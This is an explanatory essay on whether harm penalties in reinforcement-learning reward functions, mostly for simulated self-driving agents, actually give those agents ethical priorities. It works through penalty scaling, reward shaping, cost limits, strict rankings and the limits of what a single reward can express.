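# Does a reward function that penalises harm encode ethical priorities in a learned agent?

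## Reward functions, penalties and learned policies

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by scoring what it does. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game or a simulated road, and receives a number, the reward, after each step. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Engineers use the method for games, robotics and driving, and when they train a driving agent they commonly subtract from the reward for crashes. Some engineers then describe the trained agent as ethical. Whether that description is accurate depends on how a penalty for harm affects the agent and on what it means for a string of numbers to "encode" an ethical priority.

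### From reward to policy

At each step the agent observes the state of its environment. For a car, this might be its speed, its position in the lane and the distances to nearby vehicles and people. The agent then takes an action, such as braking, which changes the state. The policy is the learned rule that maps observations to actions. In most current systems it is a neural network, a large collection of adjustable numbers that start out more or less random. The reward function is a rule that the designers wrote or fitted to human judgments, and it gives the agent a number for each step. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a single drive across a junction.

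The algorithm does not try to increase the reward of any single step. It tries to increase the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 does the discounting, by multiplying a reward that lies *t* steps ahead by γ to the power *t*. The quantity that training tries to maximise is the expected return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

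Here π is the policy, *s* and *a* are the state and action at each step, and *R* is the reward function. 𝔼 is the average over everything that might happen while the agent follows π. Because the score is an average, a policy that occasionally runs someone over is still scored like any other, with the accident counted in proportion to its probability.

Suppose a car has to pass a crossing. It receives 1 point for each second of normal travel, 10 points in the second when it arrives, and −50 if it hits a pedestrian, which ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. If the car holds its speed and nobody steps out, it receives 1, 1 and 10, for a return of 1 + 0.9 + 8.1 = 10. If somebody steps out in the next second, it receives 1 and then −50, for a return of 1 − 45 = −44. We assume that braking removes all risk of a collision and delays the rest of the trip by one second, during which the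 car receives no points. The return from braking is therefore 0.9 × 10 = 9.

If a parked van beside the crossing makes the chance of a collision at full speed one in ten, the expected return of holding speed falls to 4.6, which is lower than that of braking. Without the van, the chance is one in a hundred, and holding speed has an expected return of 9.46, which is higher than that of braking. The best policy under this reward function therefore brakes for the van but not at the open kerb, where it accepts a one-in-a-hundred chance of hitting a pedestrian to save a second. Nobody wrote instructions for either behaviour; both follow from the rewards and collision probabilities.

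The agent cannot do this arithmetic because it never receives the formula. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) describes the standard set-up, in which the reward function is part of the environment and the agent receives only its output. Each time the simulated car hits a simulated pedestrian, the agent receives −50, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards behaviour that would have avoided that penalty. The number carries no information about why the penalty was given, and a designer could assign the same −50 to a scratched bumper.

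Learning ordinarily stops once an agent, such as a self-driving car, is deployed. The policy still maps observations to actions, but it does not need a reward to do this, and usually nobody computes one. The penalty changed the network's parameters during training, and any effect it still has on the car's behaviour comes through those parameters.

Designers can discourage harm through the training objective in two common ways. They can add a penalty term, which subtracts points for harm from the same total that speed and progress add to. Or they can count harm separately as a cost, and train for the highest return among policies whose expected total cost stays under a cost limit. Both are examples of a harm term, which is any part of the training objective meant to represent harm.

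### A driving agent with an ethical cost

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) describes EthicAR, a simulated driving agent trained with both a reward function and a limit on a separate "ethical" cost. The reward function rewards speed, progress and arrival, and penalises jerky driving, leaving the road and collisions. The ethical cost combines the probability of a collision with the severity of the injury for everyone involved. A "selfish" version, trained for comparison, counts only the risk to EthicAR's own vehicle. The policy chooses a sideways shift, a target speed and a planning time, and conventional control software turns these into steering and acceleration. Li and Okhrin trained the agent on 1,300 recorded traffic scenarios and tested it on 75 others, all in simulation, and assumed that the car perceives its surroundings accurately. They write that the resulting trajectories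 reflect a commitment to avoiding collisions and also "a broader sense of moral responsibility", for example by keeping more distance from vulnerable people and spreading unavoidable risk more evenly.

EthicAR also shows that a harm term can depend on information the policy doesn't have. Li and Okhrin compute the cost with a separate neural network that forecasts where nearby vehicles will go. The policy never receives those forecasts. It has to learn what it can about danger from the current and recent positions and speeds of the traffic, guided only by the costs.

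Li and Okhrin kept the sentence about moral responsibility when they revised their paper, though the public listing now describes the work in more restrained terms. They posted the paper on 19 August 2025 and revised it on 28 August and 7 November. The listing for the November version has a new title, which begins *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning* and goes on to mention the control of rare-event risk in city driving, and a new abstract that includes the phrase "ethics-aware cost signals". The November paper itself is still titled *Learning to Drive Ethically: Embedding Moral Reasoning into Autonomous Driving*. The new abstract also includes a claim that the policy cuts the frequency of conflicts by 25 to 45 per cent, but that figure appears nowhere in the body of the paper, so it is best left aside.

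### Moral goals as further rewards

Like much of the research on ethical agents, EthicAR assumes that moral good and evil are "nothing but further user-specified goals", as Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) put it in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*. On this view, a designer can give these goals their own reward function or include them in an overall one, and leave the rest to standard techniques. Knoks and Slavkovik call this reasoning sensible, if very general, but object that the people who follow it typically overlook moral philosophy.

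Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) write in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* that an agent "will behave ethically" if its designers correctly encode ethical knowledge as rewards and then correctly build those rewards into the environment in which it learns. Their example is a small game in which an agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking the path. It can throw the rubbish aside, perhaps hitting another agent, or carry it to a bin and arrive later. One reward function covers getting to work and another covers civility, and the designers must combine them so that the agent learns to use the bin.

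Changing the reward is also the most popular approach. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, sorted the field's papers by the component researchers altered to get ethical behaviour. They list 22 papers that alter the reward function, eight the policy function and nine some other component. They also remark that it was hard to see what was specifically ethical about many of the test environments. An agent that learns to avoid forbidden squares in a grid behaves the same way whether the squares represent other people's property or wet paint.

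There is a respectable argument for assuming that a reward function can encode ethical priorities. In chapter 3 of *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) state the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, received over time. If that is true of every goal, it is true of moral ones, and an engineer who wants a car to spare pedestrians has no reason to specify that goal by any means other than reward.

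The same chapter describes the reward as the designer's way of telling the agent what the designer wants. But Knoks and Slavkovik observe that textbook presentations sometimes treat the user's goal as the agent's own, with the agent maximising its own reward, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues say that the reward function can be interpreted as expressing the agent's objective. This wording is harmless as shorthand, but taken literally, it makes a claim about what the agent is pursuing based on what the designers wanted, without any examination of the agent.

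### Three readings of "encodes ethical priorities"

The claim that a reward function encodes ethical priorities can mean at least three things, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

On the *designer reading*, the reward function expresses its designers' values. Someone decided that an agent should lose points for hitting a cyclist, and how many. This is a claim about people, so one can check it by reading the code and asking the designers what they intended, even before the agent exists. EthicAR clearly fits this reading, because Li and Okhrin chose to include the risk to everyone on the road in its cost function.

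On the *ranking reading*, the reward function orders outcomes as some ethical view would order them. To check this, one calculates the scores of various outcomes and compares their order with the one the view implies. The reward function for the car at the crossing ranks a slow, safe trip above a crash, as any ethical view would. But it also ranks saving one second above avoiding a one-in-a-hundred chance of running somebody over, and few ethical views would agree. The designers might be horrified to learn this, since people with decent values can still choose a number badly.

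On the *agent reading*, the trained agent itself holds the priority, meaning that harm to others affects which actions its policy selects. Only a study of the policy, not of the reward function, can support this reading, partly because training can fail. Li and Okhrin trained stripped-down variants of EthicAR on the same ethical cost, and these did not reliably stay within the cost limit.

A weaker notion of moral agency can make the agent reading look easier to satisfy than it is. Knoks and Slavkovik quote a definition by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders, on which a moral agent is any agent whose actions can cause moral good or evil. A driving agent meets this definition because it can kill people, and Knoks and Slavkovik concede that quite simple animals might meet it too. Meeting the definition gives us a reason to care how an agent behaves, but it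 doesn't establish whether harm has any weight in the agent's choices.

The designer reading can be true while the agent reading is false, and one recent system is close to a pure case of this. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) built a module that takes over from a car's ordinary driving software when braking can no longer prevent a collision, and either holds course or swerves left or right. They write in the abstract that the system "encodes ethical reasoning as a differentiable reward signal". One version is meant to be Kantian, after Immanuel Kant's principle that one must never treat a person merely as a means. Mbrice and colleagues translate this principle into a universal duty to hold course, and they add an optional penalty term that gives −100 for any swerve that hits a pedestrian and zero for everything else. Kant scholars may object to the translation,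 but the penalty clearly expresses the designers' value.

The agent trained under the Kantian condition learned to always hold course. Mbrice and colleagues point out that a policy that ignored its input entirely would have done just as well, and they rightly decline to treat the result as evidence that the model learned Kantian reasoning. A policy that outputs "hold course" in every state never incurs the −100 Kantian penalty, but it also drives straight at a pedestrian when the lane beside it is empty. Scrambling the numbers that record where people are would not change what it does, so it cannot be giving people priority. The network that Mbrice and colleagues trained may be doing something more elaborate inside, but its behaviour gives no sign of it.

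This case also counts against the ranking reading, because the penalty term assigns zero both to driving straight over a pedestrian and to steering around that pedestrian into an empty lane.

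## What the size of a penalty says

A penalty of −100 for hitting a pedestrian is large or small only in relation to the agent's other rewards. CIRL, a driving system from 2018, subtracted 100 points for hitting a pedestrian or a vehicle. It also added one point for each kilometre per hour of speed, ten times a second, as Knox, Allievi and colleagues report in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). At 60 km/h the car gained 600 points a second, so a sixth of a second of driving offset the penalty for hitting a pedestrian.

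### Changing the numbers but not the policy

Suppose the designers of the car at the crossing multiply every reward by ten. The car now receives 10 points for a second of travel, 100 for arriving and −500 for hitting somebody. Every expected return grows tenfold, so the policies keep the same ranking. The best policy still brakes for the parked van and holds speed at the open kerb, although someone who saw only the −500 might think the designers had become more cautious.

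A less obvious change also leaves the best policy alone. Engineers often add extra rewards to guide an agent while it learns, a practice called reward shaping. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) how to do this safely. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* the amount

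$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Each step in an episode adds a potential that the next step subtracts. If the final state's potential is zero, everything cancels except −Φ of the starting state. That amount is the same whatever the agent does, so it can't change which policy is best.

Suppose the potential in the crossing example is −60 in every state during the drive and 0 once the episode has ended. With a discount factor of 0.9, this adds 0.9 × (−60) + 60 = 6 points to each step that continues the drive and 60 points to the step that ends it. The reward function now gives 7 points for a second of travel, 6 for a second of braking, 70 for arrival and 10 for hitting a pedestrian. The return is 7 + 6.3 + 56.7 = 70 from holding speed safely, 7 + 9 = 16 from a collision and 6 + 63 = 69 from braking. Each return is 60 higher than before, so the best policy is the same as under the original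 reward function, even though hitting a pedestrian now has a positive reward.

These results concern the best policy, which a learning algorithm may not find. Some algorithms learn worse when rewards are very large or very small, and engineers work around this. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a driving system from Apple whose algorithm discards experience as uninformative if its learning signal is below 1 per cent of the largest recent one. This removes about 80 per cent of the experience, and because the threshold is relative, the filter works the same way whatever the scale of the rewards.

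Added rewards are not always harmless. Knox and colleagues examined 19 driving papers, 13 of which clearly used shaping. They studied eight of those closely, and none discussed whether its added rewards preserved the best policy. One of the papers penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room.

### The rate of exchange

Rescaling and potential-based shaping both preserve the rate at which a reward function trades harm against other goods. One can express this rate as an indifference point, the probability of a bad outcome at which acting and not acting have the same expected return. At the crossing, holding speed returns 10 if nobody steps out and −44 if somebody does, for an expected return of 10 − 54*p*, where *p* is the chance of a collision. Braking returns 9. The two are equal when *p* is one in 54, or just under 2 per cent. Multiplying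 all the rewards by ten does not change this probability, and neither does the shaping that made the collision reward positive. Multiplying only the penalty by ten lowers it to one in 459.

The same arithmetic applies to EthicAR, the driving agent with the ethical cost. When an episode ends, its reward function gives 25 points for arriving, −10 for hitting another vehicle, −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and −15 for leaving the road. If waiting scores 0, and the only danger is hitting a pedestrian, going and waiting are equally good when

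$$25(1-p)-15p=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{25}{40}=0.625$$

Going therefore has a higher expected reward than waiting as long as the chance of hitting the pedestrian is below 62.5 per cent. For hitting another vehicle, the threshold is 71 per cent. The penalties also imply that a certain collision with a vehicle is as bad as a two-in-three chance of hitting a cyclist, and that driving off an empty road is as bad as hitting a cyclist.

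For a penalty of *L* points, the indifference point is 25/(25 + *L*). A designer who wanted going and waiting to break even at a risk of one in a million would need a penalty of about 25 million points. The −15 penalty is too small for that by a factor of more than a million.

This calculation covers only the end-of-episode rewards, so it doesn't predict how EthicAR drives. The full system adds running rewards for speed and progress, and it trains under a limit on the ethical cost, which is the main way it takes other people into account. The calculation also assumes that a car that waits never arrives. Usually the car can wait a few seconds and then go, so the choice is between a risk and a short delay, as at the crossing, and the risk worth taking is much smaller.

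### An audit of published rewards

Knox and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to other researchers' published reward functions. They collected 19 papers, including every one on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They chose ten to study closely and wrote to their authors, because only one of the ten papers fully specified its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode.

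They then imagined three drives. In one the car reaches its destination, in another it drives well until it crashes halfway, and in the third it stays parked. For each reward function, they added up the points each drive would collect, without discounting. They could do this for nine of the ten papers, but the simulated task in the tenth didn't allow collisions.

Seven of the nine reward functions scored driving to a certain crash higher than leaving the car parked, a choice hardly anyone would make. CIRL's reward function gave 16,900 to a crash halfway along a one-kilometre route and 0 to staying parked. The 16,900 includes a −100 penalty for the collision, which is small next to the points earned for speed over the half kilometre. One of the seven came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say it should not be judged by the safety standards of real roads.

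The two reward functions that passed this test were then given a harder one, which measured how likely a crash must be before staying parked scores as well as setting out. For LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, that probability was 3.8 per cent on a 40-metre trip, or about one crash per kilometre. (The crash score printed in the paper, −515.71, is a mistake. The formula beside it gives about −2,342, which leads to 3.8 per cent.) For a system that crosses intersections, the probability was 16.5 per cent on a 20-metre trip, or one crash every 110 metres.

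As a benchmark for a drunk teenage driver, Knox and colleagues took the crash rate of American drivers aged 16 and 17 and multiplied it by 37, an estimate of the effect of being over the legal alcohol limit. All nine reward functions gave a car that crashed this often a higher score for driving than for staying parked. Even the strictest did so for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager.

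The comparison is rough, because it sets collisions in a simulator against collisions reported to the police, and many of the route lengths are guesses. But even a hundredfold error wouldn't close the gap.

The audit doesn't show that the trained cars were reckless. A crash usually ends the episode, so the car stops earning points for speed, and that loss discourages crashing even when the penalty is tiny. The small size of the penalty matters when the choice is between driving dangerously and not driving at all.

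EthicAR's reward function seems to have the same flaw once the running rewards are included. At the desired speed, the car earns 0.7 points per step for speed alone. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, as in the simulator, that is 7 points a second, so a car that drives for three seconds and then hits a pedestrian scores 21 − 15 = 6. A car that doesn't move scores 0. The cost limit restrains EthicAR. When Li and Okhrin trained an agent on the reward function alone, it imposed more than five times as much risk on other road users as EthicAR did under its strictest limit.

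A practical objection to demanding larger penalties is that they may stop an agent from learning to drive. Early in training it drives badly, so if the penalty for crashing is very large, it may correctly learn that it isn't fit to drive and settle on never moving. Lenient penalties let it practise.

Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but deny that it justifies a lenient reward function. I agree, because how much a crash matters doesn't depend on how well the car can drive. They say designers can instead start with a policy that already drives tolerably, or write down the penalty they mean, train with a much smaller one at first, and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. They also point out that no single lenient penalty would work throughout training, because the penalty that discourages crashes without discouraging driving changes as the agent improves.

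### Driving rewards since the audit

The newest driving systems often have no single penalty for crashing. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained one policy to control every road user in a simulated town, using 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving. At the start of each episode, every driver received its own random reward weights, including one for collisions, and the policy could observe the weights of the driver it was controlling. The same network learned to take risks when the collision weight was low and to drive carefully when it was high. After training, an engineer can choose between these styles by changing the weights the network receives as input.

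Other groups have since adopted the design, and two of them give enough numbers to repeat the calculation. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) award 1 point for reaching the goal. For a collision, they deduct a weight between 0 and 3, plus a tenth of the car's speed in metres per second. For use after training, they fix the weight at 3 as part of a "careful-driver" setting. The penalty for a collision at 10 metres per second is then 4 points, so counting only these two terms, the indifference point is 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent. For a 200-metre trip, Knox and colleagues' conversion gives about one collision every 900 metres.

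In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) award 0.25 points for each of up to eight waypoints. At the highest collision weight, a driver that hits a vehicle at 10 metres per second loses 2 points, the total reward for all eight waypoints. At a tenth of that weight, the penalty is 0.2 points, less than the reward for one waypoint, and the drive continues. They want drivers with low collision weights in the simulation because a car that trains among drivers who "largely ignore" collisions has to learn to cope with them.

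At the settings meant for careful driving, both reward functions score a crash below staying parked, which most of the older ones did not. Their rates of exchange are still far more lenient than any licensing authority would allow, yet the policies can drive well. Gigaflow averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in its own simulator. The better of the two models that Sisask and colleagues trained hit one pedestrian across three sets of test routes, and that pedestrian had appeared on the road just in front of it. In ordinary traffic, avoiding a collision delays the car by a few seconds at most, so even a small penalty makes avoiding it worthwhile. A good safety record is therefore weak evidence about the rate of exchange, which affects behaviour visibly only when the car has to give up much more to stay safe.

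Adjustable reward weights can be useful, but they can also make a policy less successful at reaching its goals. *CounterPlay* (2026) describes a method that returns to the moments before a policy's failures and searches for a driving style that would have avoided them. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026), a policy that received its goal, collision and off-road weights as inputs scored 94.70 per cent at reaching goals, compared with 99.29 per cent for one trained without those inputs.

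### A price or a prohibition

A large penalty is different from a ban, even though the two can produce the same behaviour for a long time. *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), by the legal scholar Robert Cooter, defines a price as what someone pays for doing what is permitted, and a sanction as a detriment imposed for doing what is forbidden. A parking fee and a parking fine may both be twenty pounds, but only the driver who pays the fine has done something wrong.

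Cooter also argued that people respond differently to prices and sanctions. When a price rises a little, they buy a little less. With a sanction, the penalty jumps at the line between the permitted and the forbidden, so most people stay within what is permitted, and a slightly larger or smaller sanction makes little difference to them.

By this standard, a penalty term sets how much harm counts against other goals. The reward function subtracts 15 points for hitting a pedestrian, on the same scale it uses for arriving late, and nothing in it forbids the collision. The best policy therefore accepts some risk of a collision when the expected gain outweighs the expected penalty. When the penalty at the crossing rose from 50 to 500, the acceptable risk fell from one in 54 to one in 459. Further increases would keep lowering that risk but would never rule out the collision. Whether another design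 could rule it out, by giving safety strict priority over progress, is a separate question.

Gigaflow's reward function penalises crossing the line at a red light, but waiting also reduces a driver's reward, because the reward for arriving later is discounted. If the light stays red for long enough, running it yields more reward than waiting. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore limited red lights to ten seconds in training, so that drivers with a high weight on red lights never had an incentive to run one. The trained policy also waited at much longer lights in the tests, which they attribute to its habit of reacting to the current scene. So a policy can behave as though a rule were absolute even when its reward function attaches only a finite penalty to breaking it.

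People sometimes treat a fine as the price of doing what it was meant to discourage. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, where parents sometimes arrived late to collect their children. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then less than three dollars, for each child whose parents were more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents roughly doubled within a few weeks and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week. There was no such change at the four centres without a fine.

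The usual explanation is that parents had felt obliged to be on time, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggested that parents hadn't known how the centres would respond to lateness, and learned from the small fine that the worst consequence was mild. The study doesn't show which explanation is right. Only six centres, all in one city, introduced the fine, so the study also doesn't show that small fines generally backfire.

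On either explanation, the effect depends on something the parents brought with them, an obligation or a fear of something worse. The best policy for a reward function has no such starting point, and for it a fine can't backfire. Let *H* be a policy's expected number of collisions, discounted like the rewards, and *G* its expected return from everything else. Suppose policy 1 is best when a collision costs *w*₁, and policy 2 is best when it costs a larger amount, *w*₂. Then

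$$G_1-w_1H_1\ge G_2-w_1H_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad G_2-w_2H_2\ge G_1-w_2H_1$$

Adding the two inequalities gives (*w*₂ − *w*₁)(*H*₁ − *H*₂) ≥ 0, so the policy that is best under the larger penalty never has more expected collisions than the policy that is best under the smaller one. The parents in Haifa did not follow this pattern because the fine changed what being late meant to them. A collision has no such meaning in the reward function, so a designer who alters the penalty changes only how much reward each collision subtracts.

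## Giving harm priority: weights, rankings and limits

An engineer who says a car prioritises safety may mean that harm has a large weight in the total reward, that avoiding harm always comes before everything else, or that harm must stay under a limit. These are different training objectives, and they can produce different driving.

As before, let *H* be a policy's expected number of collisions and *G* its expected return from everything else. A weight *w* combines the two into one score, and training looks for the policy with the highest:

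$$\max_{\pi}\; G(\pi)-w\,H(\pi)$$

A strict priority compares harm first and uses the return only to break ties, much as a dictionary looks at the second letter of two words only when the first letters match. Policy 1 then ranks above policy 2 when

$$H_1<H_2,\qquad\text{or}\qquad H_1=H_2\ \text{ and }\ G_1>G_2$$

A cost limit *d* puts a ceiling on harm and maximises the return beneath it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; G(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad H(\pi)\le d$$

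How the car at the crossing behaves depends on whether harm is given a weight, a limit or strict priority. Without the collision penalty in its reward function, holding speed returns 10 if nobody steps out and 1 if the car hits somebody, while braking returns 9. At the open kerb, where the chance of a collision is one in a hundred, holding speed returns 9.91 on average. With a weight below 91 points per collision, the best policy holds speed, and with a larger weight it brakes. Under a limit of 0.02 collisions, it holds speed. Under a strict priority, it brakes, and would do so even if the chance of a collision were one in a billion.

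### How a cost limit produces a price

Engineers commonly train under a cost limit by converting it into a price. They write down the Lagrangian, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=G(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(H(\pi)-d\bigr),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

The number λ is called the multiplier. While λ stays fixed, the term λ*d* is the same for every policy, so the best policy is the one that maximises *G* − λ*H*. That is the weighted sum again, with λ as the weight. But the designer doesn't choose λ. The training algorithm adjusts it after each round, using a small step size η:

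$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(H(\pi)-d)\bigr)$$

Training raises the penalty weight on harm when the current policy causes more harm than the limit allows, and lowers it, but never below zero, when the policy causes less. When training settles, either the harm is exactly at the limit or the weight is zero.

Suppose half of the car's drives pass the open kerb and half pass the parked van, where the chance of a collision is one in ten. Holding speed past the van returns 9.1, only 0.1 more than braking. A car that never brakes causes 0.055 collisions per drive. The best policy and its multiplier depend on the limit as follows.

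| Limit on collisions per drive | Best policy within the limit | Multiplier, in points per collision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | Never brakes | 0 |
| 0.03 | Brakes for half of the vans | 1 |
| 0.004 | Brakes for every van and at a fifth of the open kerbs | 91 |

A limit of 0.06 doesn't bind, so harm carries no penalty, and the car takes a one-in-ten chance of hitting a pedestrian to gain a tenth of a point. Even a weight of 2 points per collision would have made the car brake for every van. A limit can therefore be more lenient than a small penalty, and a designer can't tell this from the limit alone.

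With a limit of 0.03, the car has to brake for some vans, and the best it can do is choose them at random. It treats people behind identical vans differently because the limit doesn't require it to brake for every van.

The multiplier also depends on where the car trains. On a route with only open kerbs, a car that never brakes causes 0.01 collisions per drive, so the limit of 0.03 no longer binds. The multiplier then drops from 1 to 0, even though nobody's view of how much pedestrians matter has changed.

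Limits have an advantage, because a designer may be able to defend an accident rate, for instance by comparing it with that of human drivers, without knowing how many points to deduct for a collision. Designers can also combine a limit with penalties, as Li and Okhrin did in EthicAR.

### Ordered norms in MoralityGym

In *MoralityGym*, Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to approximate a strict ranking with weights. They built 98 small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody intervenes in a way that kills one. The agent earns 100 points for reaching its goal and loses 100 if a trolley hits it. The software separately computes a moral cost from a "morality chain", a list of norms in strict order of importance.

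In one of these worlds, the agent has three options. If it does nothing, five people die. If it pulls a lever, three people on another track die. If it pushes a bystander into the trolley's path, only the bystander dies. The agent should pull the lever if avoiding personal harm ranks above minimising deaths, and push the bystander if the order is reversed.

Each norm gives a policy a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means full adherence. Rosen and colleagues then combine the scores in a weighted average. The lowest of the *k* norms has weight 1, and they calculate the others from the bottom up:

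$$w_{i-1}=\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\sum_{j=i}^{k}w_j+1\right)$$

Here β is the smallest difference in a norm's score that counts as significant. With two norms and β = 0.01, the higher norm gets a weight of (1 + 1)/0.01 = 200. The weights grow quickly as the chain gets longer. In a chain of six norms with the same β, the top norm gets about 21 billion times the weight of the bottom one.

The result still isn't a strict ranking, because the lower norm can outweigh a difference of less than 0.005 in the higher norm's score. A difference of 0.005 is worth 200 × 0.005 = 1 point, which is the most the lower norm can contribute.

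A policy that always does nothing scores lower than one that kills the bystander with a push once in a thousand runs and otherwise pulls the lever, even though avoiding personal harm ranks first in the chain. The first policy scores 1 for avoiding personal harm and 0 for minimising deaths, since all five people die, so its weighted total is 200. The second scores 0.999 for avoiding personal harm and about 0.4 for minimising deaths, so its weighted total is about 199.8 + 0.4 = 200.2.

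The gap hardly matters for a benchmark. Rosen and colleagues estimate each score from 100 runs by default, so the smallest difference they can observe in a yes-or-no norm is 0.01, well above the gap. But a difference of 0.005 in the chance of killing somebody on a road would be enormous.

*MoralityGym* (2026) trained agents on 14 combinations of scenario and morality chain. One agent learned from the task reward alone. Another learned from the task reward minus 50 times the moral cost, a multiple given in the paper's extended version. Two more trained under a cost limit of zero, one using a Lagrangian multiplier and the other using constrained policy optimisation, which restricts each update to nearby policies that should respect the limit. The table shows each agent's average score across the 14 combinations, where 1 would be perfect adherence to the chain.

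| How the agent chose or learned its actions | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward minus 50 times the moral cost | 0.91 | 0.786 | 0.996 |
| Cost limit, constrained policy optimisation | 0.74 | 0.470 | 0.906 |
| Random actions | 0.45 | 0.051 | 0.955 |
| Cost limit, Lagrangian multiplier | 0.25 | 0.019 | 0.764 |
| Task reward only | 0.23 | 0.019 | 0.520 |

The agent with a fixed weight on moral cost did best in all 14 scenarios. The agent with the multiplier did worse than random actions in 13 of them. It scored higher than the agent with no moral cost in four scenarios, lower in six and the same in four.

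Both limit-based agents had the same ceiling, so the difference between them comes from the training algorithm. The multiplier started at 0.001 and had to rise while the agent was already learning to head for its goal, which may explain part of the difference. Rosen and colleagues didn't test this.

The strong result for the fixed weight also needs careful interpretation, because the trolleys in these worlds follow predictable tracks and the available choices usually differ by at least one death. In such a world, a large weight and a strict ranking nearly always favour the same action. They can favour different actions when the agent has to compare small risks, which is most of what a driver does.

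### Weights that guarantee an order

A finite weight can sometimes produce the same best policy as a strict ranking. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues wrote an algorithm that combines the agent's own reward with an ethical reward so that an agent maximising the total puts the ethical objective first. The ethical reward reflects both what is forbidden or required and what is praiseworthy but not required. The researchers assume that ethical behaviour is possible in the environment.

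A suitable weight exists because a finite environment has only finitely many policies that always take the same action in a given state. Let δ be the gap in ethical reward between the ethically best policies and the next best, and let Δ be the largest difference in the agent's own reward between any two policies. If the weight on the ethical reward is greater than Δ/δ, no gain in the agent's own reward can make up for even the smallest ethical shortfall.

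At the open kerb, a weight just above 91 points per collision is enough to make braking the best action. If the chance of a collision were one in a million, the weight would have to be about a million. The necessary weight depends on the smallest risk in the environment, and no finite weight is enough if risks can be arbitrarily small. A weight that gives harm priority in one town may therefore fail to do so in another.

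Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues extended the approach to several moral values in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (2026). As Knoks and Slavkovik describe the set-up, each value has its own reward function, and the values are ranked in a single order. The agent learns to maximise the reward for the highest value, then the reward for the next, and so on. The ranking also includes "achievement", the agent's own objective, which can never come first but may come before some of the moral values.

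Knoks and Slavkovik regard this as an improvement on a single reward, because an action can now be good in one respect and bad in another. But they object to the fixed order. If you promised to meet a friend for dinner and pass a drowning child on the way, the child's welfare matters more than the promise. In other situations, according to what they call the received wisdom in philosophy, the promise might matter more. A promise to drive somebody to hospital could well outweigh sparing a child a grazed knee, so no single order of welfare and promises is right in both cases.

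A designer could reply by splitting the values more finely, ranking "saving a life" above "keeping a serious promise" and "preventing a graze" below both. This helps with the cases the designer thinks of, but it means the designer has already weighed each case and the agent receives only the results.

They also object to placing achievement anywhere but last, because the agent will then sometimes pursue its own objective at the expense of a moral value. With achievement last, they say, we can see the agent as choosing the most rational of the moral policies.

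### What a single reward cannot express

The reward hypothesis says that every goal amounts to maximising expected reward. Whether it holds depends on what counts as expressing a goal. If a goal is just one policy that the designer wants, the hypothesis is almost trivially true. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a reward that is +1 when the agent does what the desired policy would do and −1 otherwise.

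But a designer may want to allow several policies. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that no reward function can express some of these goals if the reward depends only on the current step and not on the agent's history. In one of their examples, with two states and two actions, the agent must take a different action in each state.

Suppose a traffic controller attends to two streets in turn and must keep exactly one of them open, no matter which. For both acceptable policies to be optimal, the reward function has to make opening and closing equally good in each street. But then the policies that open both streets or close both are also optimal. To rule these out, the reward for one street would have to depend on what the controller did in the other, which is possible only if the designer adds that earlier choice to the state.

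Abel and colleagues sampled random goals in small environments, defining each goal as a set of acceptable policies. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, no reward function could express some of these goals. They provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function when there is one and reports when there isn't. They also show that a goal may have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single reward function that works in both, which is a problem for anyone who wants to train an agent in one environment and use it in another.

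Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) showed in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that when a goal is a set of preferences over uncertain outcomes, the hypothesis holds if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and the fifth concerns how preferences carry over from one step to the next.

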